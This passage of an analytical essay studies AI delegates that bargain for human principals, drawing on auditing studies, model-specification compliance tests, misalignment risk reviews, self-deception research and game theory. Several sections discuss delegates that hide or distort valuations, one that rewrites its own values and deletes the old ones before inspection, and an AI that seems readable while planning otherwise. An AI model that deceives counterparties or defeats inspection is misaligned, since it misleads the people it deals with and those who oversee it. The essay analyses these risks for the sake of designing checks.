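| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 24.2% | Does not deter her |
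| Average over tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.6% | Does not deter her |

Under forfeiture, an honest Ana would prefer an equal split without any check once the false-alarm rate passed 21.4%, so the two larger figures in that column are too generous. The most promising combination is the best tool with the milder penalty, which could accuse more than a fifth of honest claimants and still work, though only against a lie as large as this one.

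Detection rates also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeating an audit won't help much if it misses the same behaviours each time. Whether a check deters Ana depends on how often it catches her kind of lie, and understating a valuation is not among the 14 behaviours tested.

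### Why a rival's delegate may be different

Some of the differences help Ben. He knows that Ana would gain by moving her figure for X towards his 40, so he can test that suspicion directly. He doesn't have to guess what might be wrong from an almost unlimited list, which Sheshadri and colleagues identify as the harder part of an audit. He could also use a far stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the researchers used it.

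Other differences make Ben's task harder. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through a short, narrow course of extra training, which tends to leave traces that are easy to read. They acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit. Values that a delegate acquires gradually, along with everything else it learns, may be more diffuse. They also scored the investigator on whether it named the behaviour, but Ben needs to know how much the delegate values X. A delegate that values X at 60 instead of 70, as in Ana's cautious lie, would behave almost normally.

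The builder's motives also matter, because a builder can make a system look different from what it is. AuditBench aimed for hard but fair targets, whereas Ana would profit if Ben failed.

An AI that would honour a bargain has a reason to be readable, because the other side won't deal with it otherwise. But it has a stronger reason to seem readable while planning something else, because it would then get the benefit of the bargain without keeping its side. Suppose Ben insists on an equal split unless he can read Ana's delegate. An honest, readable delegate gets her 63.6 points, 13.6 more than the equal split. A delegate that looks just as readable but shows a false 41 gets her 74.8, or 24.8 more than the equal split.

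So Ben learns something from an inspection only if a dishonest delegate would have looked different to him. If he can't understand parts of the delegate, a dishonest one could offer him any reassurance that an honest one could. Understanding most of it isn't enough, because the part he doesn't understand may be the part that matters.

Even if Ana and Ben each had a delegate that served its principal perfectly, they would both still want X and would have to divide it. So their case is not covered by an argument sometimes made by people who worry about bargaining with a superintelligent AI, that anyone able to read such a system well enough to trade with it could build one that shares their goals instead, and wouldn't need to trade.

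The argument is also weak if Ana's delegate is only a short program with a table of values, because Ben can read all of it and rule out a hidden second valuation.

### Do published specifications describe what models do?

Ben might prefer to rely on a public statement of what the delegate values. The closest thing today is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), for example, Anthropic says it wants its model to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the tests OpenAI has published to measure how well its models follow it.

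*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 generated prompts for each of 118 statements. In the main test, each developer's own model judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so failures are probably rarer in everyday use.

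An inspector might see these failures even from a developer that means what it writes, and no one suggests that these companies published false descriptions to win a better share of something. If Ben treated every departure from a delegate's specification as a lie, he would accuse nearly everyone, because a model that fails 18.4% of the time has only about a 2% chance of completing 20 independent prompts without a failure. He would have to look for a pattern of failures that favours Ana.

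Some of the failures stem mainly from OpenAI's document rather than from the models. It required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. When several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the wording of the statement.

Firm rules are easier to check. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, separated hard constraints (those worded with terms like "must") from softer guidance, and tested each model on the hard constraints in its own developer's document. Anthropic's Claude Haiku failed none of 88 tests and Claude Sonnet failed 3 of 87, while OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 58 of 160. This is encouraging for a committed utility function, since "value X at 70" is much closer to a hard constraint than to advice about tone.

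The comparison between companies is unclear because the version of GPT-4o was 16 months older than OpenAI's document, and the document itself is probably harder to follow. The two Claude models also failed about 19% of the tests based on its hard constraints. Age doesn't fully explain the gap, since the newer GPT-5.5 still failed 31.7% of a matched set of tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the Claude models.

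The result also depends on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer had models from three companies mark a sample of the same stored answers. The three judges put GPT-4o's failure rate on OpenAI's hard constraints at 35.0%, 22.5% and 42.5%, but they ranked the tested models almost identically. So a mediator could use such a test to find out which of two delegates follows its specification more closely, but whether a delegate met a fixed pass mark would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

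A division rule most needs detail on how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, and this is where model specifications are weakest. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The study traces this to principles that contradict each other, leave room for interpretation or are too coarse to separate a better answer from a worse one. Ana's delegate could follow an instruction to care about both regions and still weight them 70/30 or 41/59.

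More explicit instructions don't always make an AI agent comply. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests of AI agents on open-ended tasks where some actions would break EU law. Telling the agents which law applied, giving them its text and showing them examples of the breaches to avoid raised their average compliance from 31% to 44%. The best model reached 70%. Following a number in a table should be far easier than these tasks. But if Ana writes her valuation into a language model's instructions, Ben can read it and still can't assume that the model will act on it.

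### Can a developer rule out hidden aims in its own model?

A developer has much better access to its model than Ben would have to Ana's delegate. It knows how it trained the model, can inspect every part of it and can watch it at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses such evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour generally. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received and direct tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the arguments are, and a model that could mislead one kind of test might mislead several.

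METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

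This review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions at its request. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to do well on those tests.

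A mediator can accept far more uncertainty about a shaded valuation than about catastrophic misalignment. Even so, two details of this case are bad for Ben. First, Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, arguing that the expected harm is low and acknowledging that some forms may be harder to find than it expects. A delegate that behaves well everywhere except in the division of X and Y would be misaligned in this way. Second, METR's main reassurance, that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, doesn't help him, because a delegate needs hardly any capability to act on 41 instead of 70.

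## Can a delegate be sincere and still misrepresent its principal?

Suppose Ana would get 70 points from owning X, but her delegate holds the figure 41. The delegate acts on that figure and reports it. A check for lying compares what the delegate reports with what it holds, so the delegate passes, and Ana gets the same 74.8 points she would have got by lying. This can happen in at least three ways without anyone intending it.

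| | X is worth to Ana | Ana believes | Delegate acts on | Delegate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is wrong about herself | 70 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| The delegate is an inaccurate copy | 70 | 70 | 41 | 41 |
| The delegate is wrong about itself | 70 | 70 | 70 | 41 |

Comparing the delegate's report with its behaviour exposes only the error in the last row. Comparing the delegate with Ana's own opinion also exposes the inaccurate copy. If Ana is wrong about herself, Ben needs evidence of what X is really worth to her.

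The figures don't show intent either. A delegate that Ana ordered to lie has the same figures as one that is wrong about itself, and a delegate she deliberately built to value X at 41 has the same figures as an inaccurate copy.

### When Ana has fooled herself

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who knows she is lying may give herself away, and lying takes mental effort. If she believes the falsehood, she avoids both problems, and others may punish her less if they discover it. If the theory is right, a claimant gains more by believing whatever suits her when conscious lies are easier to detect.

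Ana could fool herself because her valuation depends partly on her beliefs. If she persuades herself that the soil in Y is better than it is, she will sincerely put more points on Y.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) with 288 people, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with a prize for accuracy. Accurate estimates would have averaged about 50%. Those told about the €15 averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%.

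That difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it is no longer significant if one very pessimistic member of the control group is left out. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

The extra confidence also made contestants more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant got a hint about their result that was right 75% of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points, even though contestants could say only one sentence. The researchers also briefly trained some employers to spot lies, which would have been the most useful test for a mediator. But by chance, very few contestants in those sessions got a misleading hint, so the results are hard to interpret.

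Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate themselves more when they expect to persuade others. Participants could look for information about their own performance, and they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. So Ana wouldn't have to invent anything, because she could read more reports about Y's good soil than about its bad soil.

The field study *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) comes closer to measuring values. It surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random shortly before each debate. Debaters became more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that other teams arguing the same side would win. These effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor a tenfold increase in the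 prize for accuracy removed them.

But the researchers also had debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, and found only weak evidence that debaters shifted towards their own side. This is a reason to expect that a dispute would distort what Ana believes about the land more than what she wants from it. The study's effects were also only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, which tend to use more polarising topics and may suffer from publication bias.

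### What each side thinks it deserves

Self-serving beliefs can also prevent agreement. In a series of experiments, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others asked pairs of students to settle a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case file and predicted what a judge who had also read it would award. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'.

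Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used this case with 49 pairs of business students. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle before the judge's award applied, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In 26 pairs, the plaintiff expected the judge to award an average of $21,783 more than the defendant expected, and nine of these pairs never settled. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked both sides to list the weaknesses of their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

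Warning people about the bias had no such effect in earlier experiments. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

The bias seems to come from how people read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein's review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), attributes it to selective evaluation of information. In one of the experiments, people learned which side they were on either before or after reading the case, and pairs who learned it beforehand settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction.

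Hiring a professional may not help. According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research shows that lawyers and law students are also prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client.

These experiments measured predictions and opinions about fairness, not valuations, but a delegate needs all three. Suppose Ana and Ben each sincerely expect a court to give them land worth 65 points. Delegates that share those expectations will both reject a division that gives each of them 63.6. No division gives both of them 65, so at least one of them is wrong, but even a perfect check for lying would not detect the error because both are sincere.

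The same bias can affect judgments about how much weight each claimant should get. Babcock and colleagues cite a study that asked people to set fair pay for someone who worked ten hours, when a colleague who worked seven received $25. They chose $35.24 on average if they were the ten-hour worker and $30.29 if they were the colleague.

### Is there a true figure to find?

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts the argument that self-deception can help people deceive others, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (Pinker, 2011), he argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one false. The part of the mind that holds the accurate one must control what information reaches the other part. A person with only the false representation is simply mistaken.

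A good enough inspector could find the 70 if Ana's mind, or a delegate modelled closely on it, contains both 70 and 41, but not if it contains only 41. The experiments on persuasion don't show which case is more common, because they measured what people believed, not whether a more accurate belief was also present in their minds.

Pinker also argues that a false belief is a poor way to change behaviour, since it will affect every other decision that relies on it. If you dress too warmly, you could set your thermometer to read five degrees too high, but then you might leave your potted plants outside on a freezing night. It would be better to change your rule for what to wear.

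If Ana believes that X is worth only 41 points to her when it is really worth 70, she should be willing to swap all of X for all of Y, which would leave her with 30 points instead of 70. An error that affects all her decisions therefore harms her. If she acts on 41 when dividing land with Ben but on 70 everywhere else, she probably has access to the accurate figure.

### When the delegate is a poor copy

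Even if Ana knows exactly what she wants, she has to convey it to a delegate. She could describe her preferences in writing or let the delegate learn from her choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two methods in a study of 267 people in the United States.

Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one agent the 13 choices and another the instructions, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Each person then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. A real payment depended on one randomly selected decision, either the person's own or an agent's, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

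| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

As few as two well-chosen past decisions were as useful as the written instructions. A description by Claude worked nearly as well as the choices themselves, so the problem was mostly how people wrote, rather than the use of words. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as people's instructions.

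The advantage of three percentage points is modest, and it varied between people. The agent given the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent they wanted to act for them. Among people for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not clearly better than guessing.

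Even the better method got about a quarter of the choices wrong. Some of these errors probably reflect people's own inconsistency. The agent that saw past choices was right 99% of the time on easy questions. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did no better overall, at 75%.

The choice of AI model also matters when a person's written instructions conflict with their choices. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. So Ana could give two delegates the same evidence and get two different valuations, even if everyone is honest.

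An inaccurate copy of Ana's preferences can help or hurt her. If her delegate holds 60 instead of 70, she gains 6.4 points, the same as from the cautious lie. If it holds 80, she gets 58.3 points, 5.3 fewer than with an accurate delegate. The effects of random errors of this size nearly cancel out over many divisions, but self-serving errors always benefit her.

### How accurate a copy does Ana need?

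Making the delegate transparent to Ana would not make it safe for her to let it decide everything. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call letting an agent decide everything *universal delegation*. It is rational if, for every possible set of options, the principal expects the agent's choice to turn out at least as well as any option she could choose herself.

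Their theorem gives an exact condition, assuming that both sides maximise expected utility and that the range of possible options is rich enough. For every pair of options a and b, if Ana would strictly prefer a to b after learning everything her delegate believes and wants, the delegate must strictly prefer a too. So whenever the delegate thinks one event more likely than another, Ana must consider the first at least as likely.

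A small error is enough to break this condition. Suppose X is worth 70 to Ana, but her delegate values it at 65. Given a choice between X for certain and a 67% chance of getting both regions, Ana would rather have X, but the delegate would take the gamble. However transparent the delegate is, it will get some decision wrong.

Delegating a narrower set of decisions is much less demanding. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely can bet on it at an unknown price. A forecaster puts the chance at 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. The principal should let this forecaster decide whether to bet, whatever the price turns out to be, even though at some prices she would disagree with its decision if she knew its forecast.

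A delegate that holds 65 even benefits Ana in the division with Ben, where she gets 66.7 points instead of 63.6. She might be content with a delegate that is good enough for her purposes, but Ben needs to know which way it errs.

### When the delegate is wrong about itself

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Language models may not meet this condition. A model's answer to "how much do you value X?" and its choice between X and something else are separate outputs, and training doesn't guarantee that they agree.

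Mazeika et al. and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* both found gaps between models' stated preferences and what they do. Neither result proves that a model is mistaken about itself, because its preferences might really change with the question. Evidence from inside the model doesn't resolve this yet, because a probe trained on stated choices could match them even if something else drove the model's behaviour in other situations.

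Ellis and Huang's results suggest one way such errors could arise. GPT-5.4 wrote descriptions of people's preferences based on their choices, then used those descriptions to predict new choices. It was right 71% of the time with its own descriptions and 74% with Claude's descriptions of the same people, so some of its errors came from how it had described the preferences. These were other people's preferences, but a delegate describing its own values also has to put them into words and could make similar errors.

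Ben can avoid such errors by inferring the figure from the delegate's choices instead of asking for it.

### What would expose a sincere error?

One approach is to give Ana choices with real consequences. Suppose that, with some probability q, a mediator lets her choose one whole region, gives Ben the other and ends the matter there. An honest Ana chooses X and gets 70 points. If she has falsely reported 41, she has to choose Y to keep up the pretence, and gets 30. Otherwise, adjusted winner applies as usual. Lying is then worse than honesty when

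(1 − q) × 74.8 + q × 30 < (1 − q) × 63.6 + q × 70,

which requires q to be above about 22%.

A single choice between regions wouldn't catch a report of 51, so detecting smaller lies again requires choices between X and various chances of getting everything.

The mediator has to put these choices to Ana herself, because a delegate that wrongly holds 41 will sincerely choose Y. Asking her should expose an inaccurate copy. It also exposes Ana's error about herself if her choices are more accurate than her opinions, as the weak shift in the debaters' charity allocations suggests. But if she mistakenly believes that Y has better soil, she'll choose Y and end up worse off.

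Asking the same question in different ways catches figures that depend on the wording, but it would wrongly flag many honest people. It would also pass a delegate with 41 written in a table, since that delegate would answer every version consistently. In one pair of questions from Ellis and Huang's experiment, people chose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then between a 25% chance of the first prize and a 20% chance of the second. The second question divides both chances by four, so someone who weighs prizes by their probabilities should choose the same way both times. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general type.

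An inspector who compares the delegate's report with evidence from its internal workings could discover that the delegate is wrong about itself, or find a hidden accurate figure of the sort Pinker describes. The comparison can't expose an inaccurate copy that contains only the wrong figure. If the inspector finds a mismatch, they still have to work out whether the delegate was lying or mistaken.

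The most promising way to reduce self-serving errors is to record Ana's valuation before she knows what she could gain from it. The bargaining experiments support this, since people settled more often when they learned their role only after reading the evidence. A delegate could learn from choices Ana made before the dispute began. This would not correct ordinary inaccuracy, and the record may be out of date if her circumstances have changed. If the dispute has already started, the mediator could ask her to list why X matters to her before she reports a figure, much as Babcock and colleagues asked people to list the weaknesses of a legal case.

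Prevention matters because small errors are hard to detect afterwards. Suppose wishful thinking lowered Ana's figure from 70 to 64. She would gain 3.7 points, and the hypothetical tool whose error has a standard deviation of 10 points would detect the error only about 9% of the time. The shift is about as large as the one in the follow-up experiment on confidence, though nobody has shown that valuations shift by the same amount.

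### Correcting an error and punishing a lie

A penalty deters a liar because she can avoid it by telling the truth. A claimant who is sincerely wrong thinks she is already telling the truth, so the penalty can only make her take more care or refuse to take part. Extra care may not help much, since the debaters' beliefs stayed biased even when the reward for accuracy was ten times as large. Ellis and Huang's participants often couldn't tell which of two delegates represented them better, so a fine for using a poor delegate would often punish people who couldn't tell it was poor.

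Sincere errors also add to the false alarms that honest claimants face. Suppose a check flags 5% of accurate delegates, and one delegate in five is inaccurate enough to always be flagged. An honest claimant who doesn't know how accurate her delegate is then has a 24% chance of being flagged. Under forfeiture, that risk is enough to make Ana prefer an equal split with no check.

A gentler response is to correct the figure without imposing a penalty. If the mediator discovers that X is worth 70 to Ana, adjusted winner gives both sides 63.6 points, and nobody has to decide whether she lied. But this doesn't deter deliberate lying. Ana gets 63.6 points if the mediator catches the lie and 74.8 if not, so with a 60% detection rate she averages 68.1, more than she would get by reporting honestly. Leniency for sincere mistakes would also give Ana a reason to deceive herself, or to claim that a deliberate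 lie was a mistake.

The direction of errors across many disputes can help distinguish some of these cases. Inaccurate copies should err in both directions, while liars shift their figures towards the other side's. But self-serving beliefs shift figures the same way lies do, so the pattern can't show whether a claimant deceived only the mediator or also herself.

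## Does a principal gain by building a delegate that wants the wrong thing?

Ana gains by building a delegate that values X at 41 instead of her own 70, as long as Ben sends one that holds his true values. Such a *distorted delegate* is built to truly hold values different from its principal's, because those values win a better share. If Ben distorts his delegate too, both of them can end up far below an equal split. Inspection can't expose a distorted delegate the way it exposes a lie, because the delegate acts on the same 41 it reports and an interpretability tool would find no hidden 70.

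Replies in 2010 to Dai's proposal that each member of a group should have an AI negotiator raised this objection. One reader imagined a person whose ideal amount of some good is 6, who could program an AI to want 12 and to settle for 6 if the other AIs gave way on something else. A reply suggested telling your AI the truth and letting it do the lying if the AIs can't read each other's minds, and letting it rewrite itself if they can. Even reading utility functions directly from people's brains might not help, because people could rewrite their own preferences first. Doing so would get them what they originally wanted, though it might leave their later selves unhappy. Dai agreed that this was a problem, and a standard one in bargaining theory.

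An AI that can rewrite itself is especially hard to inspect, because Ana doesn't have to lie to it. She could truthfully say that X is worth 70 to her and ask the delegate to do its best. The delegate could then work out that it would do better if it valued X at 41, change its valuation, delete the old one and open itself to inspection.

### When both sides distort

Ben can do the same. If he expects Ana's delegate to hold 70/30, he does best by building his own to value X at 69, one point below hers. His delegate then wins Y by 31 to 30 and collects 28% of X as compensation. His share is worth 71.2 points to him, and hers is worth 50.4 to her.

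The table gives the results in true points. A *faithful* delegate is one that holds its principal's true values.

| | Ben's delegate is faithful (40/60) | Ben's delegate is distorted (69/31) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate is faithful (70/30) | Ana 63.6, Ben 63.6 | Ana 50.4, Ben 71.2 |
| Ana's delegate is distorted (41/59) | Ana 74.8, Ben 50.4 | Ana 36.4, Ben 36.4 |

If both distort, adjusted winner gives each of them the region they like less. Ben wins X by 69 to 41, and Ana wins Y by 59 to 31. Ben's delegate is ahead on points, so it gives Ana 9% of X. By their true values, Ana ends with 30 + 0.091 × 70 = 36.4 points, and Ben with 0.909 × 40 = 36.4.

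Game theorists call this pattern *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side wants to distort if the other is faithful, and to be faithful if the other distorts. There are two stable results, one good for Ana and one good for Ben, and nothing in the game determines which will happen. If they both randomise, the result is stable when Ana distorts 35% of the time and Ben 44%. They then average 57.7 and 59.0 points, and both distort in about 16% of cases. Since each still does better than the 50 points from an equal split, the threat of distortion alone isn't a reason to give up on adjusted winner.

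### Why the delegates won't trade back

After a collision, Ana and Ben each value their own share at 36.4 points and the other's at 63.6. Two human liars would soon notice this and swap, which would give them exactly the division that honest reports would have produced.

Their delegates would refuse to change the division, because it is efficient by the values the delegates hold. Ana's delegate values its own share at 62.7 points and Ben's at 37.3, and Ben's delegate values its own share at 62.7 and Ana's at 37.3.

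How much this matters depends on who controls the land afterwards. In Dai's scheme, one of the AIs eventually takes over everything, so the principals might never get to correct the result. If the delegates only bargain and then hand the land to Ana and Ben, the two can swap it themselves.

But the chance to swap also makes distortion safer. If Ana and Ben expect to get 63.6 points each after a collision instead of 36.4, each does better with a distorted delegate whatever the other does. They would both distort, swap shares and end up where faithful delegates would have left them. This is harmless if the swap goes smoothly, but either of them could hold out for more in the second round of bargaining, when the only figures anyone has checked are false.

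### Distortions that cancel out

The collision happens only because Ana's figure for X falls below Ben's. Suppose Ana's delegate values X at a and Ben's at b. As long as a is larger than b and they add up to at least 100, Ana keeps a fraction 100/(a + b) of X. If she lowers her figure by 10 and Ben raises his by 10, the sum doesn't change, so each still gets 63.6 points. The same is true of any equal distortions of up to 14 points each.

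Economists studied this kind of problem long before anyone proposed AI delegates. In a *distortion game*, each claimant chooses a utility function to present, and a bargaining rule selects the outcome as if those functions were true. This model fits distorted delegates well, because the outcome doesn't depend on where a delegate's values came from.

In the simplest case, two claimants divide one good, such as a sum of money. Suppose Ana and Ben use Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of their utilities, and they get nothing if they don't agree. If Ana's satisfaction grows with the square root of her share and Ben's grows in proportion to his, the rule gives Ana only a third. She would get half if she presented herself as indifferent to risk. In general, each claimant does best to present the least risk-averse version of their preferences, whatever the other does, and the money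 is then split equally. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, attributes this result partly to Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. It assumes that nobody can claim to enjoy risk. Distortion arguably makes this division fairer, because a cautious claimant no longer gets less for being cautious.

With several goods, claimants can also distort how much they like one good compared with another, and no single distortion is always best. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) identified some of the equilibria, which are combinations of distortions where neither claimant can gain by changing only their own. Their outcomes include the divisions a market would produce if both claimants had the same income and neither could buy more than the whole of any good.

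For example, suppose Ana and Ben have €50 each, and X is priced at €55 and Y at €45. Ana spends all her money on 91% of X. Ben buys Y and spends his last €5 on the rest of X. Adjusted winner produces the same division from honest reports. Sobel's theorem covers a class of rules that includes a close relative of adjusted winner, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

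Under adjusted winner itself, Brams and Taylor's theorem about the best lie shows what these equilibria look like in whole numbers. Given the other's figure, each side does best when Ana's is one point above Ben's, so any such pair from 41 and 40 up to 70 and 69 is stable. The pairs at the two ends are the cases in the table where only one side distorts. With a pair in the middle, such as 55 and 54, both delegates are badly distorted, but Ana gets 64.2 points and Ben 63.3, which is almost the division that honest delegates would produce.

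So distortion doesn't have to waste anything if each side correctly anticipates the other. Kıbrıs extends Sobel's results to more claimants and to public goods, under extra conditions, but warns that manipulated outcomes may be inefficient by the claimants' true values. Ana and Ben risk this inefficiency whenever they guess wrong about each other, which could easily happen with thirty stable pairs.

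### Misleading one's own agent

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) asked whether people should tell the truth to software that acts for them. They studied agents that play a game repeatedly and learn from the results. Each user tells their agent what they want, and the agent does its best with that information. A user can gain by misleading their own agent, because the other agents are also learning and adapt to what it does.

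In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity produced, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost honestly to their agents, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If the first firm instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. That is too much given the firm's true cost, but the second firm's agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8. The first firm then earns 1/32, a gain of 12.5%, while the second firm's profit falls by 44%.

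If each firm misleads its agent in the way that is best for itself, both claim a cost of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50, which is 28% less than with honesty. Unlike in chicken, a firm that went back to the truth on its own would earn even less, so distortion is more persistent here than between Ana and Ben. Whether a designer should expect one distorted delegate or two depends on the rule and on how the delegates respond to each other.

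Both players can even do better by misleading their own agents than by being honest with them. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, the first player has an action that is best whatever the second player does, and earns 2 if both tell their agents the truth. If both mislead their agents, the payoffs approach 3 for the first player and 4 for the second. The first player's false report works as a promise to play a different action, which the second player prefers.

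*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general test of whether a principal can gain by misleading her delegate. Her gain is the best result she could get by describing herself to the delegate in any way she likes, minus the result she gets by describing herself honestly. If the gain is zero, Dube calls the delegate loyal, and the principal can do no better than to be honest with it. This is close to a definition, but it is useful because it separates the principal's honesty towards her delegate from the delegate's honesty towards everyone else.

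A literal delegate reports whatever figure Ana gives it. With Ben at 40, she gains 11.2 points by telling it 41 instead of 70. A loyal delegate would report 41 on its own after Ana told it 70, so she would have no reason to lie to it. Inspection can stop the loyal delegate's lie to Ben by forcing delegates to be literal, but this gives Ana a reason to lie to her own delegate, where Ben can't see it.

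Dube proves a related result about limits that a platform places on delegates, such as a cap on bids. If a limit keeps an honest principal from her best result, but she could still reach it by giving a false description, then honesty is no longer her best policy. The platform can restore honesty by putting that result out of her reach whatever description she gives.

Dube had 25 production models from five providers bid for a client in simulated auctions. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the winner paid their own bid, so the best bid was half the item's value to the client. Dube then applied a cap that the models didn't know about, which cut the part of any bid above 40 to two-fifths. A client who truthfully reported a value of 200 got a bid of 64 instead of 100. To get 100, the client would have had to claim a value of about 380.

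With each of the 25 models, the best reports overstated the client's value, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 on average depending on the model. But 17 of the models made exactly the same bids, and the gain from overstating follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of the cap. The experiment confirms that current models bid sensibly enough for the theory to apply, though it isn't evidence about users, because no person chose what to report.

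The results depended heavily on how the limit worked. With a hard cap of 40, honesty was the best policy for all 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 units. When five of the models instead chose from a list of permitted bids that included the best one, honesty was best for four of them and clients lost almost nothing. GPT-4o kept choosing a bid that was too high. Dube leaves bargaining as an open problem, so it is unknown how far these results apply to disputes more complex than Ana and Ben's.

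### Racing to commit, and blurred inspections

Ana could win by publishing her distorted delegate before Ben has built his, just as a driver wins at chicken by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Once Ben sees that her delegate holds 41 and can't change, his best reply is 40, his true value, and she gets her 74.8 points.

This seems to require that Ben can see her delegate clearly. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell found that even slight noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the first player's advantage. Suppose Ben's inspection is wrong 1% of the time, and he is certain that Ana has chosen a faithful delegate. If the inspection shows 41, he concludes that it is an error and ignores it, so Ana can't change his behaviour by sending a distorted delegate. In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016), Turocy explains that if neither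 player randomises, the only equilibrium left in Bagwell's example is the one that would arise if both moved at the same time.

Ana can still get her favourite result when the inspection is noisy, because that result is also an equilibrium when she and Ben choose at the same time. But she is no longer guaranteed it. Ben could now plan to send his 69/31 delegate whatever the inspection shows. If Ana expects that, her best choice is a faithful delegate, and she gets 50.4. With a perfect inspection, Ben's plan would not be credible, because he would abandon it as soon as he saw a 41.

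Bagwell's result also depends on ruling out randomisation. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that his game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise and, when the noise is small, the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. If the first player occasionally does something else, the second player can't dismiss a surprising observation as an error. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that in almost all games with more players, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when a little noise is added.

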